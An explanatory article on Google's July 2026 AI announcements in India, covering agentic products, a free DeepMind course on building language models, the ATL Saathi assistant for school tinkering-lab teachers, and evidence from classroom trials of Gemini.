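# Google's agentic AI, education and health initiatives for India, announced in July 2026

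## What Google announced in Bengaluru

On 14 July 2026 Google held I/O Connect India, its yearly developer conference for the country, in Bengaluru, the centre of India's software industry. The company announced AI tools, courses and partnerships for Indian developers, companies, schools and hospitals. I/O Connect is a regional follow-up to I/O, the conference where Google shows new products to developers each May. Google (2025) counted the previous year's event as the third in India, which makes this one the fourth.

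Entrepreneur India's *Google I/O Connect India 2026* (2026) reports that more than 1,500 developers took part, along with eight Indian startups that Google had picked to show what people build with its technology: Adya, Emergent, Knit, Policybazaar, redBus, Sivi, Superjoin and VideoSDK. Policybazaar, which compares insurance policies, and redBus, which sells bus tickets, are startups only in a loose sense, since both are long-established consumer brands.

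Karnataka's chief minister, D.K. Shivakumar, spoke at the opening. He praised what Search, Android, YouTube, Maps and Google Pay had done for students, businesses and government, the news agency IANS reported in *Google launches new AI tools, partnerships to support India's AI ecosystem* (2026). He also presented state proposals that were separate from Google's announcements. Karnataka wants to found what it calls India's first public AI university and to build energy-efficient data centres, with sites under consideration near Bengaluru and in a coastal district, Rao reported in *Google launches new AI initiatives as Karnataka pushes for green data centres* (2026). Shivakumar hinted that Google might take part in the data centres.

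Preeti Lobana, who runs Google India, described a shift in which AI "moves from answering queries to securely executing tasks", and said the company's job was to supply the infrastructure and safeguards for it. Manish Gupta, who heads the India and Asia-Pacific work of Google DeepMind, the company's AI research laboratory, argued that the good AI does for people is as much a measure of progress as the size of the models. Hsiao similarly saw the event as an attempt to rebuild Google's India strategy around everyday use, in *Google pushes India from AI demos to daily deployment* (2026), an article for the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES.

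### Models and agents

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's billions of numbers, called weights, so that its prediction of the next fragment of a text gets closer to the actual one. A network that does this well enough can also answer questions, write code and reason through problems. Many current models are multimodal, meaning they take in images or speech as well as text.

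Google has two families of such models, and the difference between them matters for several of the Indian projects. Gemini is proprietary, so customers can send it requests but cannot get a copy of its weights to inspect or change. Gemma is open-weight, which means anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own computers and change it. People usually do this by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model a little further on a smaller, specialised set of data. MedGemma, for instance, is a version of Gemma that Google trained on medical text and images, and a hospital could fine-tune it again on its own labelled photographs of one skin disease. Google calls this "open-sourced AI" in its announcement, but "open-weight" is more exact because downloading the weights does not give a person the data used to train the model.

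An AI agent is a system built on a language model that uses tools and takes actions towards a goal. Suppose the owner of a small clothing shop tells an AI system that three customers have not paid her this month and asks for help. A chatbot writes a polite reminder and perhaps explains how to filter a spreadsheet for unpaid invoices, but leaves her to do the rest. An agent with access to her accounts and email finds the three invoices in her ledger, checks the bank record in case one of the customers has since paid, emails each of them a message with the right amount, and sets itself a reminder to check again on Friday.

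The same language model could power both the chatbot and the agent, but the agent also runs in a loop. Ordinary software gives the model a goal and a list of tools. The model selects a tool, the software runs it and returns the result, and the process repeats until the model indicates that it has finished or a person stops it. The loop also makes mistakes harder to correct. A shopkeeper can fix a wrong amount in a chatbot's draft bill, but an agent will already have sent the bill to the customer. *Building the safety foundations for India’s agentic future* (2026), Google's security post for the event, makes the related point that once software can act by itself, safety has to be part of the design from the first day rather than left to a final check before launch.

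Google's use of the word "agentic" for these products goes back to its main I/O conference on 19 May 2026, where the chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*, welcomed his audience to "the agentic Gemini era". He didn't strictly define the term, but he presented a range of products that do things for their users. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the new model, was to be the first of a series "combining frontier intelligence with action". Antigravity, a platform for programmers, had expanded to run groups of agents. Search was to get agents that watch for information in the background. The main product on show was Gemini Spark, a personal agent that runs on virtual machines (simulated computers) in Google's cloud, so it keeps working when the user's laptop is shut. Spark started with a small group of testers and was to go next to subscribers of one paid plan in the United States.

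The phrase has a commercial side, since a customer who moves from chatbots to agents tends to buy much more of what Google sells. Each turn of an agent's loop uses more tokens, the small units of data that a model reads and writes. Pichai measured the growth of AI use in tokens and put Google's total at more than 3.2 quadrillion a month, about seven times the figure a year earlier.

### The list

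Google made its Indian announcements in several posts. *Deepening our commitment to India’s AI ambition* (2026) covers education, health, languages and cloud services, *A Full-Stack Engine for India’s Startups* covers the help for founders and app developers, and the security post covers the rest. Among the partners in the table, IISc is the Indian Institute of Science, a research university in Bengaluru, and NASSCOM is the trade association of the Indian software industry. The Atal Innovation Mission is a government programme that funds workshops in schools. AIIMS is the All India Institute of Medical Sciences in Delhi, a public hospital and research institute. The IITs are public engineering institutes, and Flipkart is an online retailer.

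| Initiative | Intended users | Indian partner | Status on 14 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Research Foundations, a free 56-hour course on building language models | Students, developers | IISc, NASSCOM | Available |
| ATL Saathi, a Gemini-based assistant for school workshops | Teachers | Atal Innovation Mission | Pilot (100 schools in 2026) |
| Models for leprosy and for sexual and reproductive health, built on MedGemma | Patients, health workers | AIIMS | Research |
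| Gemini Live, a voice and text assistant, in more than 25 Indian languages and dialects | General public | None named | Available |
| Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, in Indian data centres and off the public internet | Regulated industries, public sector | None named | Available |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash with processing inside India | Companies, startups | None named | Available |
| Sec-Gemini v3, a cybersecurity agent | Security teams | Flipkart, as a tester | Limited testing |
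| CAPSEM, which shuts each agent in its own virtual machine | Startups that build agents | None named | Available as open source |
| Standards for safer logins and for payments by agents | Developers | None named | Open standards that Google promotes |
| Studies of online scams and of firmware security | Researchers | IIT Delhi, IIT Madras | Research |
| Three accelerator programmes | Startups | None named | Launched |
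| App-building course for 10,000 people | Developers | Governments of Rajasthan, Odisha and Madhya Pradesh | Planned |

Less of what Google announced is agentic than the speeches suggest. Sec-Gemini is an agent. CAPSEM and the payment standard are tools for people who build agents, Google offers Gemini 3.5 Flash partly through a platform for building them, and one of the accelerators looks for startups that work on them. The course teaches people to build models. As Google describes them, the teachers' assistant, the medical models and the new languages for Gemini Live belong to the older kind of AI that answers questions or interprets pictures. These would also reach the largest number of ordinary Indians.

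The last column needs some caution because it relies on Google's own statements. "Available" means that Google said people could start using something, not that anyone outside the company had counted users or tried it out. Most press reports from 14 and 15 July restate Google's material, in places word for word. Google wrote of CAPSEM that if an agent is compromised, "the wider system remains fully protected". That is a strong promise for any security product, but Entrepreneur India printed the same sentence as fact, without attributing it to Google or citing a test.

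The accounts differ in small but awkward ways. Google's security post says IIT Delhi is working on the early detection of scams and financial fraud, and IIT Madras on cryptographic protections in firmware, the low-level software built into devices. Entrepreneur India says the two institutes are researching "agentic safety", including "Guardian Agents" that limit risks to institutions. Google's post doesn't mention guardian agents, so the magazine may have had a fuller press release. The accounts also give the number of languages as both "25" and "over 25", sometimes within one article. Google is the main source for most of the initiatives, and the useful outside evidence comes from technical documentation, earlier research on the same tools, and the partners' own records.

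### From the Delhi summit to Bengaluru

Several of the July items had precursors at the AI Impact Summit, which India hosted in Delhi in February 2026. The summit was the fourth in a series of international meetings on AI that bring together governments, companies and civil society. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) sets out Google's programme there. The main item was a set of new fibre-optic routes linking India with the United States and several places in the southern hemisphere, in addition to a $15 billion investment in Indian AI infrastructure that Google had already announced. Google also opened two worldwide funding competitions of $30 million each, one for public services that use AI and one for scientific research. It announced a partnership with Karmayogi Bharat, the body responsible for a government training platform that serves more than 20 million public servants. It also announced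 a certificate in using AI at work for students and people early in their careers, and the non-profit Wadhwani AI would bring the certificate to India.

In *Accelerating discovery in India through AI-powered science and education*, Hassabis, Ibrahim and Kohli (2026) promised Indian researchers access to Google DeepMind's scientific models through a public funding body, the Anusandhan National Research Foundation. They also announced a plan with the Atal Tinkering Labs, the Atal Innovation Mission's school workshops, which by their count serve more than 10,000 schools and 11 million students. Google would help bring robotics and coding into the curriculum, fit Gemini into teachers' work and build students an AI assistant with safeguards.

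ATL Saathi follows most directly from that plan, but it is narrower. The February text described an assistant for students as well as help for teachers. The product Google launched in July is for teachers, and it began with about 1% of the schools.

Other announcements are less closely tied to the Delhi summit. Google had presented live speech translation for ten Indian languages there, and the wider language range of Gemini Live continues that effort in a different product. The promise to process data inside India is older than the summit. Free Press Journal's *Google I/O Connect India 2025 Big Announcements* (2025) lists local processing for Gemini 2.5 Flash, an earlier model. The 2026 announcement made a similar commitment for an updated model.

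### Why India, and who else is there

India has over 900 million internet users, most of them under 24, and some of the cheapest mobile data in the world. Unlike China, it lets foreign AI companies compete for these users. Google said in February that India was among its top three countries for both the Gemini app and AI Mode, its conversational search, and Hassabis and colleagues wrote that Indian students lead the world in daily use of Gemini. But heavy use does not necessarily bring in revenue. In late 2025 Google, OpenAI and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, all gave away paid plans in India. Google did so through the telephone company Reliance Jio and Perplexity through its rival Airtel, while OpenAI offered a free year of its low-cost ChatGPT Go. In the BBC's *Why tech giants are offering premium AI tools to millions of Indians*, Tarun Pathak of the research firm Counterpoint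 said the plan was to get users into the habit before charging them. He added that even if only 5 per cent of the free users went on to pay, the number would still be large. He also thought the companies wanted the data, because they can learn from the ways such a varied population uses AI.

Google was competing with OpenAI and Anthropic in India and was not in the lead. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT, Google Gemini, Perplexity Premium Plans Go Free In India*, India had become the largest market by daily users for both ChatGPT and Gemini, but in November 2025 about 46 per cent of ChatGPT's monthly users in India opened it every day, compared with 14 per cent of Gemini's. OpenAI then used the same Delhi summit to start a national programme with the Tata Group, one of India's largest conglomerates, and OpenAI (2026) reported more than 100 million weekly users in India. Two days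 earlier Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had opened an office in Bengaluru with partnerships in business, education and agriculture. It called India the second-largest market for Claude.ai, and nearly half of the use there was for programming and mathematics.

By the autumn, OpenAI's efforts in India closely resembled Google's. OpenAI held its own developer event in Bengaluru in October, where Vijaye Raji, its technology chief for applications, told Business Standard about new Hindi voices, speech that mixes Hindi with English, and products that cope with patchy connections (*India is shaping how OpenAI builds products, says CTO Vijaye Raji*, 2026). In November, the company's India head, Prabhjeet Singh, said that India now had more weekly ChatGPT users than any other country. *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026), EconoTimes' summary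 of his interview, doesn't give the number of paying users, but Singh said the challenge was turning users into subscribers.

The companies also court the same institutions. OpenAI had supplied more than 100,000 education licences to Indian universities and colleges by September, as Dhruvaraj reported in *India is OpenAI’s biggest student market globally* (2026). One recipient was AIIMS in Delhi, the hospital whose researchers are building on Google's MedGemma.

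## A free course on building language models

In July, Google offered Indian universities a free course on how systems like ChatGPT work, whereas OpenAI had offered them access to ChatGPT itself. The course, AI Research Foundations, teaches students to build a small language model and to adapt a larger one. Telangana Today's *Google launches AI initiatives to boost innovation in India* (2026) counts it among the company's "new initiatives". However, Google DeepMind had launched it with University College London (UCL) in October 2025, according to Blockchain.News' *Free AI Research Foundations Curriculum by Google DeepMind and UCL* (2025), and it was already open to learners anywhere. The July announcement added a set of organisations that would take it to Indian students.

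Most Indian students are outside the intended audience for Google DeepMind's course, *AI Research Foundations*. Its home page on the training site Google Skills describes the intended learners as university students and "community learners" who are proficient in the programming language Python and study computer science, mathematics, physics or another technical subject.

Eusebe and Yeh (2026) explain in *Broadening advanced AI education across Africa* that Google DeepMind worked with the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences to adapt the course material to African settings, and that the case studies come from research in Africa. Google's July announcement mentions no Indian equivalent, but a college could make its own. The course's programming exercises are public in Google's *AI Research Foundations* (2025), under licences that let anyone adapt or translate them if they keep the required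 credits and notices.

### From counting words to a transformer

The curriculum has eight courses. Google DeepMind's *01 Build Your Own Small Language Model*, which takes about six hours, begins with n-gram models, an older kind of language model that predicts the next word from the few words just before it. The simplest is the bigram model, which uses only one previous word. Building one takes nothing more than counting. Suppose the whole training text is four sentences:

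- the bus is late
- the bus is full
- the train is late
- the bus stopped

The word "is" occurs three times. Twice the next word is "late" and once it is "full". The model's estimate of the probability that "late" follows "is" is therefore:

P(late | is) = count of "is late" ÷ count of "is" = 2/3, or about 67%

To write a sentence, a program starts with a word, draws the next one at random in these proportions, and repeats. Starting from "the", it will produce "the bus is late" with probability 3/4 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 1/3. It will sometimes produce "the train is full", a good sentence that appears nowhere in the training text.

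That same sentence shows the weakness of the method. After "the train is", the model gives "full" a probability of 1/3, exactly as it would after "the bus is", because it doesn't use any words before "is". Longer runs of words help up to a point, but the number of possible runs grows rapidly with their length. A vocabulary of 10,000 words has 100 million possible pairs and a trillion possible triples, and most of the triples will never appear in any training text, even if they make sense.

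The second and third courses take about four hours each and cover what learners need to build a better model. In Google DeepMind's *02 Represent Your Language Data*, learners split text into tokens and turn each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. Training gives similar embeddings to words that people use in similar ways, so some of what a model learns about buses carries over to trains, whereas a bigram table has no such link between the two words. Learners also practise designing a dataset with a Data Card, a structured record of where the data came from and what it is suitable for.

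In Google DeepMind's *03 Design And Train Neural Networks*, learners build a multilayer perceptron, a basic neural network, and use it to sort examples into categories. They learn backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to an error so that training can adjust it. They also learn to spot overfitting, where a network does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. Sarda, a learner, explains overfitting in the published notes *Deepmind AI Research Foundations Part 2* as confusing signal (the pattern that holds in new situations) with noise (the coincidences of one dataset). In the four example sentences above, the fact that only buses are ever full is noise.

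The fourth course, Google DeepMind's *04 Discover The Transformer Architecture*, covers the design behind Gemini and nearly every other large language model. A transformer's main addition is attention, which lets distant earlier words affect a prediction. Given the unfinished sentence "The train that we booked for the wedding party is", a bigram model predicts the next word from "is" alone. A transformer scores how relevant each word so far is to the current position, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and blends information from the words in those proportions. If "train" gets a weight of 0.6 and "party" 0.2, most of the blend comes from "train", eight words before "is".

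A transformer computes new attention weights for every sentence, whereas the bigram table stays fixed once the counting is done. In the practical work, learners plot these weights to see which words affect a prediction. They also learn about masked attention, which hides later words during training so that the model can't copy the answer, and multi-head attention, which computes several sets of weights in parallel. Like the bigram model, the transformer outputs a probability for each possible next token.

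### Adapting a bigger model

Few Indian colleges could afford to train a competitive large model from scratch, but fine-tuning an existing one is affordable. Google DeepMind's *05 Fine-Tune Your Model* teaches this in eight hours, making it the longest of the courses with listed times. Learners first adjust all the weights of a small model. For larger models such as Gemma, they use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added weights.

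The saving is easy to work out. A language model stores its weights in large grids of numbers called matrices. One with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns holds 4,194,304 numbers, and full fine-tuning can change every one of them. LoRA freezes that matrix and trains two thin ones, the first with 2,048 rows and 8 columns, the second with 8 rows and 2,048 columns. Multiplying the thin matrices gives a full-sized grid of adjustments, which the software adds to the frozen original:

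new weights = W + B × A

Each thin matrix holds 16,384 numbers, so the two together hold 32,768, which is 0.8% of 4,194,304. The 8 is called the rank of the update.

The rank limits the form the adjustments can take. At rank 1, every row of adjustments is a multiple of one row, and at rank 8, every row is a mixture of the same eight rows. Such adjustments are often enough to get a model that already writes good Hindi to answer in the format a clinic uses, but they may well not be enough to teach a model a language that was almost absent from its original training. LoRA mainly saves memory, because training software keeps several extra numbers for each weight it adjusts. It doesn't cut computing time by 99%, because every training example still has to pass through all the frozen weights.

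The sixth course covers alignment, which here means getting a model's answers to match what people want and to avoid harm. AIMS South Africa's *Align Your Model* describes a version for African universities. Learners study reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model is then trained to give answers that score well. They also use direct preference optimisation, a newer method that trains the model on the pairs without a second model. Suggested projects include building a safety filter for chatbots in African languages and testing a model for stereotypes.

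Google DeepMind's *07 Accelerate Your Model* is a seven-hour course on training with a single GPU, the type of chip that does most AI computing. Learners estimate how much memory and computation a model needs, then reduce both and fine-tune a version of Gemma with 4 billion weights. By a rough calculation, full training in a common set-up takes 16 bytes for each weight: 4 for the weight itself, 4 for the correction and 8 for running averages of past corrections. A model with 4 billion weights therefore needs 64 gigabytes, far more than a cheap GPU has. With LoRA, the original weights are frozen and take 8 gigabytes if stored at 2 bytes each, and the update adds little to that.

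The eighth course, AIMS South Africa's *Capstone*, is a project in which students define a problem with measurable goals, find or collect data, build and evaluate a solution, write down its limitations and present it at an event. The suggested topics include crop disease, translation and credit scoring for people without bank accounts, all of which would also suit India, but most of the datasets offered are African.

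An Indian student may not have been able to take all eight courses in July. AIMS South Africa's *Courses* (2026) notes that some were "not yet released" on Google Skills, without naming them. The site has pages for the first five and the seventh, so the missing ones are probably alignment and the final project. The times listed for the six courses with pages add up to 33 hours. Google advertises 56 hours, which may include 23 for the two missing courses.

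### The route to Indian students

Individuals can sign up for the course on Google Skills. The July arrangements are mainly for institutions, which can build the material into their own teaching and follow their students' progress on the site. Google said that IISc had already started doing this, but did not say how many students or which degree programmes were involved. NASSCOM was to add the course to FutureSkills Prime, the training platform it runs with the Indian government's IT ministry.

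A third route is through AVPN, a network of philanthropic funders and social investors in Asia. Google.org, the company's charitable arm, funds AVPN through its Asia-Pacific AI Opportunity Fund to distribute this course and other teaching material. AVPN will work with local partners in India, which Google did not name. Google also did not give a funding amount for India or a target number of learners.

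Google's plan for Africa is much more specific than its plan for India. Google.org gave $4 million to the FATE Foundation, a Nigerian non-profit, to train lecturers and supply teaching kits, Eusebe and Yeh report. AIMS South Africa's *The programme* describes a semester-long university course with more than 40 programming notebooks. A first group of teachers met near Cape Town in June 2026, and the course is to reach 30 universities in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa by 2028. Outsiders will be able to check whether it meets that target, but there is no comparable target for India.

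Learners earn Google Cloud skill badges and certificates, which Google calls "industry-recognized" but which are not university qualifications. One badge, Google DeepMind's *Train A Small Language Model*, covers framing a research problem, building a simple tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), preparing a dataset and training a small model. Its listed time is 1 hour 45 minutes. To earn it, learners complete a timed set of tasks without step-by-step instructions, and Google marks the work automatically.

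People who already know the material can take the test without taking the course. That is fair to experienced programmers, and a practical test is better evidence than a certificate for watching videos. But an employer who sees the badge can infer only that the applicant passed a short exercise, not that they spent 56 hours on the subject.

### Enrolments, completion and jobs

Google's main evidence of success is that the course has had more than 38,000 enrolments worldwide. These are sign-ups, and Google didn't say how many people finished or whether someone who joined several of the courses was counted more than once. The company also said that learners had told it the course helped their professional development, but it didn't report how many it asked or exactly what they said.

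Usually, few of the people who sign up for a free online course finish it. In *The MOOC Pivot* (2019), Justin Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente studied Harvard and MIT courses on the platform edX. About half of those who registered never opened the course material, and only around 3% of all participants in 2017–18 completed their course, compared with 46% of those who had paid for a verified certificate. Students who pay are probably more committed to begin with, and paying may also make them more committed.

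At a 3% completion rate, 38,000 enrolments would mean a little over 1,100 people finishing worldwide. This is only an illustration, because the edX figures are old and cover single courses in many subjects. This curriculum is several courses long, which should lower completion, but it attracts people who can already program, which should raise it. A lecturer, a timetable and a grade would probably help more than anything about the website, so the arrangement with IISc could matter more than one would expect from the sign-up count, if other universities copy it.

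*Google Expands AI Education and Agentic AI Support in India* (Chakraborty, 2026) named adoption by institutions as one of the things to watch after the launch. By December 2026, neither Google nor its partners had published figures for Indian enrolments or completions.

The job prospects of people who finish the course are harder to judge. In February 2026 the Indian government's Press Information Bureau cited Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, which ranked India first in the world for growth in AI hiring, at about 33% a year. That supports the general case for training, but a growth rate doesn't show how many jobs there are, and "AI hiring" covers much work besides building models. The news was worse elsewhere in Indian technology. Tata Consultancy Services, the country's largest IT services company, announced in July 2025 that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, roughly 2% of its staff.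 Its chief executive, K. Krithivasan, denied that productivity gains from AI were the reason and cited mismatched skills and people the company could not redeploy.

A sceptic would say that most companies will never train a language model, and instead rent one and write ordinary software around it. Google's July offer of Gemini 3.5 Flash to Indian businesses works this way, and a developer can use it without knowing how attention weights are computed. On this view, a student looking for work would do better to spend 56 hours on databases, security or connecting a model to a company's existing systems.

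This is a good argument against expecting thousands of jobs in building models from scratch, but it is weaker against the rest of the course. AIIMS researchers working on medical models need data preparation, fine-tuning and careful testing, as does any company that wants to adapt an open-weight model to its records. Even a developer who only rents models has to judge when a model's output is reliable, and someone who has seen a small network memorise its training data is less likely to trust a perfect score on familiar questions. The government's IndiaAI FutureSkills scheme supports 13,500 students in AI research and training, from undergraduates to doctoral students, so a free course could add a lot of people at little cost. NASSCOM is well placed to find out whether the course helps them, since its member companies do much of the hiring and could compare applicants who hold the badge with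 similar ones who don't.

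## ATL Saathi, an assistant for teachers in school workshops

ATL Saathi is for schoolteachers who run robotics and electronics workshops, often without being specialists in either subject. "Saathi" is Hindi for companion. Google built the tool with the Atal Innovation Mission, a programme that NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy institute, started in 2016 to encourage innovation and new businesses. The Mission also supports 72 business incubators and hopes some children will eventually move from the school workshops to a startup of their own.

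### The labs and their teachers

An Atal Tinkering Lab is a room where students in grades 6 to 12 build things with sensors, robotics kits, 3D printers and hand tools. The aim is for them to learn by working on practical problems instead of memorising textbooks. The Press Information Bureau's *From Classrooms to Creation Labs* (2025) reports 16 lakh (1.6 million) projects, including farm tools and health devices, from 1.1 crore (11 million) students in 10,000 labs. That is one project for every seven students and 1,100 students per lab, about the size of a whole school, so the student count probably includes many children who use the lab only occasionally. The government plans to add 50,000 labs in government schools over five years from 2025.

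Many of the teachers who run the labs are not specialists in all the technologies they have to teach, as Sify, an Indian technology site, pointed out in its report on the launch. The IT company Capgemini paid for an earlier project to train lab teachers. According to the assessment of that project, the teachers typically had 4 to 20 years of teaching experience but only 1 to 4 years of experience running a lab.

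Teachers already had some help. The Atal Innovation Mission has about 6,200 volunteer mentors, or fewer than one per lab. Its 2024 guide for schools, *Integrating Innovation in School Education*, also lists teacher training, messaging groups and a service for queries. Another of its schemes, ATL Sarthi, offers labs structured mentoring and is separate from Google's tool despite the similar name. Telangana Today reported that the scheme would support 379 labs in Telangana.

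### From training module to project plan

ATL Saathi is a web application for desktop computers. *Empowering India's next generation of innovators with ATL Saathi* (Ajjarapu and Dhar, 2026) explains that the application starts by helping teachers learn the curriculum themselves. The Mission's training modules are in NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions and makes study material from a chosen set of documents. For each of 12 core modules, the teacher gets a summary, an infographic, a short video and a quiz in place of longer training videos.

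The application also has a project planner, which covers 10 modules. A teacher who needs an idea for a class can ask for several projects that suit the grade and module. Google calls this "push". When a student brings a problem, the teacher can enter it and get instructions for building a solution, which Google calls "pull". Gemini 3.5 Flash generates both the projects and the instructions. Teachers can use any of eight languages and get answers and materials in the same language. Ajjarapu and Dhar don't list the languages.

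Mistakes are easier to catch in the study material than in the project plans. The Mission's staff could check all 96 summaries, covering twelve modules in eight languages, before teachers see them. But the planner writes a new design for each request, so nobody can check it in advance.

Suppose a girl in grade 8 notices that the school's vegetable beds dry out over the weekend and wants to water them automatically. Her teacher types the problem into the planner and gets assembly steps, a wiring diagram and safety precautions. The steps might tell the class to push a moisture sensor into the soil, connect it to an Arduino (a small programmable circuit board) and program the board to run a pump for ten seconds whenever the soil is too dry. The precautions might include keeping the battery away from the water.

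Some errors in this plan would be harmless. If the program reversed the comparison, the pump would run in wet soil and stay off in dry soil, but the students would soon notice and learn something from fixing it. A wiring error could be more serious. A small pump may draw 200 milliamps, but a pin on a common Arduino board should supply only about 20, so the pump needs its own power supply and a transistor or relay to switch it. If the diagram showed the pump connected straight to the pin, the class could burn out the board. The worst error would be having students wire up the school's ordinary 230-volt pump without warning them that mains electricity can kill.

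The teacher should catch such errors, since the students see only what she passes on, but the teachers who most need the planner are the least likely to spot a bad diagram. In the Capgemini assessment, only 40% of teachers said their training had covered Arduino boards. A volunteer mentor or a physics teacher could look over the plan, but Ajjarapu and Dhar don't describe any expert check on individual designs or give an error rate. One safeguard would be a small library of tested circuits for pumps, motors and lamps, which the planner could reuse instead of drawing new ones.

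### The February plan and the July pilot

The plan that Hassabis and colleagues set out in February included an assistant for students and a feature for teachers. The July description of ATL Saathi leaves out the teachers' feature, which would have let them get help by pointing a camera at a faulty circuit, or by asking how to replace a missing robot part with materials they had to hand. Losing the camera matters for a novice, because it could have shown the model the circuit the class had actually built, including any loose wire. Ajjarapu and Dhar repeat the promise of a student assistant but give no date for it.

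Starting with teachers makes sense because an adult then reads each answer before a child acts on it. But students may use Gemini sooner through their textbooks. Hassabis and colleagues also announced a deal with PM Publishers to print QR codes in two million books for 2,000 schools. Scanning a code opens a version of Gemini that summarises the book and answers questions about it.

Google wants to extend ATL Saathi from 100 pilot schools to 10,000, but did not say when. There seems to have been no news of the pilot between August and early December 2026, so it is unclear how many of the 100 schools were using the tool by then. Ajjarapu and Dhar hope teachers will report less administrative work and more confidence in helping students build things. Such reports would be more convincing if the Mission also surveyed similar labs without the tool. With 10,000 labs and only 100 places, it could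 choose the pilot schools by lottery and compare them with the rest.

### What earlier teacher training achieved

Capgemini's project had a similar aim to ATL Saathi but used human trainers. It ran from December 2019 to December 2024 and reached 240 teachers in 120 labs. Two-thirds of the teachers in the assessment had attended a week of training or less. The share who felt confident with the technology rose from 60% before training to 93% after, and 93% said they could guide students through a prototype on their own.

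These numbers are weaker evidence than they appear, because the assessors report no comparison group and a rise in confidence doesn't necessarily mean a rise in skill. They also don't say how many people they asked, but all the percentages are consistent with 15 teachers and 27 students. If those were the sample sizes, the number of confident teachers rose from 9 to 14.

Students complained of broken laptops and motors, flat batteries and missing tools. Teachers described slow repairs, a shortage of supplies and internet trouble. Lab sessions often lasted only 45 minutes, which left some projects unfinished. ATL Saathi may save a teacher an evening of preparation, but it needs a working computer and can't fix any of these problems. It was also unclear who should fix them. The assessment notes that NITI Aayog was more responsible for the equipment than Capgemini.

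### Trials of Gemini in Lucknow and Sierra Leone

The most rigorous Indian research is about a different Google product, Guided Learning. This mode of Gemini takes students through a problem with questions and hints instead of giving them the answer. Fab AI, a group that evaluates AI in education, worked with Google DeepMind to test it at City Montessori School, a private school with many campuses in Lucknow.

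Valdes Aspillaga (2025) registered the trial's design in advance in *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning*. The trial covered about 100 classrooms on seven campuses, with some 4,150 students in grades 8 and 9. A computer randomly assigned half the classrooms to use Gemini in about half of their maths lessons for eight or nine weeks, while the others had ordinary lessons. The same teachers taught both groups, so better teachers in one group would be unlikely to explain a difference in results. But a teacher who picked up a good explanation from Gemini could also use it in the ordinary classes, which would make the tool's effect look smaller. Field staff came every day to help teachers and keep the laptops charged, a service that few schools could expect outside a trial.

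The main outcome was to be the students' scores in a maths test, but the early figure that Google released in February was about their requests to Gemini. According to Hassabis and colleagues, students were trying to deepen their understanding, rather than looking for a quick answer, in almost three out of four conversations. The figure doesn't measure what they learned, and it can't be compared with the other classes because they didn't use Gemini. Guided Learning also steers students towards explanations, so some of the result may reflect its design.

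The school's manager, Geeta Gandhi Kingdon, presented the study at a Google event in January 2026, about a month before the Gemini lessons were due to end. She said that AI tutors "can help students develop conceptual clarity", but City Montessori School's *Prof. Geeta Gandhi Kingdon, Manager, CMS, at the AI for Learning Forum* gives no test scores. Google and Fab AI do not appear to have published any by December. They do have data from the trial, because *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning*, by Valdés Aspillaga, Khawar and Roman, uses some of it to plan a larger trial at the same school.

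The larger trial covers physics and chemistry in 240 classrooms, with about 9,000 students in grades 6 to 8. The classes with Gemini use it for two 35-minute lessons a week over about 13 weeks, about 15 hours in total. A separate organisation sets and scores the tests. Fab AI's August 2026 registration listed the trial as ongoing.

Fab AI and Google have results from a similar maths trial in Sierra Leone, with 1,763 students in 48 classrooms. Students with Guided Learning scored 0.258 standard deviations higher than the others, Ghahramani (2026) reported in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*. An effect of that size would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), the technical report by Google and Fab AI, gives a p-value of 0.029, which means that if the tool had no effect, chance alone would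 produce a gap at least this large about 3% of the time.

Google also describes the gain as 1.2 to 1.7 years of learning in eight weeks. That conversion depends on how much students normally learn in a year. Dividing 0.258 by those figures gives a normal year's progress of only 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations. Google bases the conversion on low- and middle-income countries, where students often progress slowly, so the same gain would equal fewer years in a school where students learn faster.

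The trial is still good evidence that Gemini can help when teachers plan the lessons and lead the discussion. Most students benefited, but those already strong in maths gained the most. The same pattern would be a problem for the tinkering labs, which the government wants to extend to poorer districts.

### Evidence on AI help for teachers

ATL Saathi helps teachers, so the more relevant question is whether such help improves lessons. Google's *Measuring the impact of AI on teaching and learning* describes a study with 700 educators and 9,000 students in Don Bosco schools in northern Italy. Teachers used Gemini to prepare material and reported spending 70% less time on administrative tasks. They also found that 80 to 99% of the students in each class mastered the skills in the lesson plan. The evidence came from surveys, focus groups and records of more than 560 teaching activities. Google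 doesn't mention a comparison group, so readers can't tell how many students would have mastered the same skills anyway. The reported time savings may also be inaccurate, because people often misjudge how much time a new tool saves them.

The education company Eedi worked with Google DeepMind on an exploratory trial in five British secondary school classrooms in summer 2025. Eedi reported that AI tutoring with a person involved did better than human support alone. ATL Saathi also keeps an adult between the model and the child, but a new lab teacher may not be able to correct the AI the way a tutor who knows the subject can.

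Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026) describes a Stanford review of more than 800 papers on AI in schools, only 20 of which gave strong evidence that a tool had caused a change in learning. The existing trials make it plausible that ATL Saathi could help, but none of them tested whether an AI-written plan helps a non-specialist teach electronics.

### Computers, children's data and dependence on Google

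Even well-equipped schools can run short of computers. Three of the larger campuses in the Lucknow science trial could give Gemini to only 40% of their classrooms instead of half, because they didn't have enough devices or computer-lab space. ATL Saathi needs much less equipment, since one teacher can prepare a lesson on one computer and print the plan. It still needs a desktop computer and an internet connection, and Ajjarapu and Dhar mention no offline version. Google's AI training for Indian schoolteachers, run with several state governments, is "mobile-first", so a phone version of ATL Saathi would probably suit many of the same teachers.

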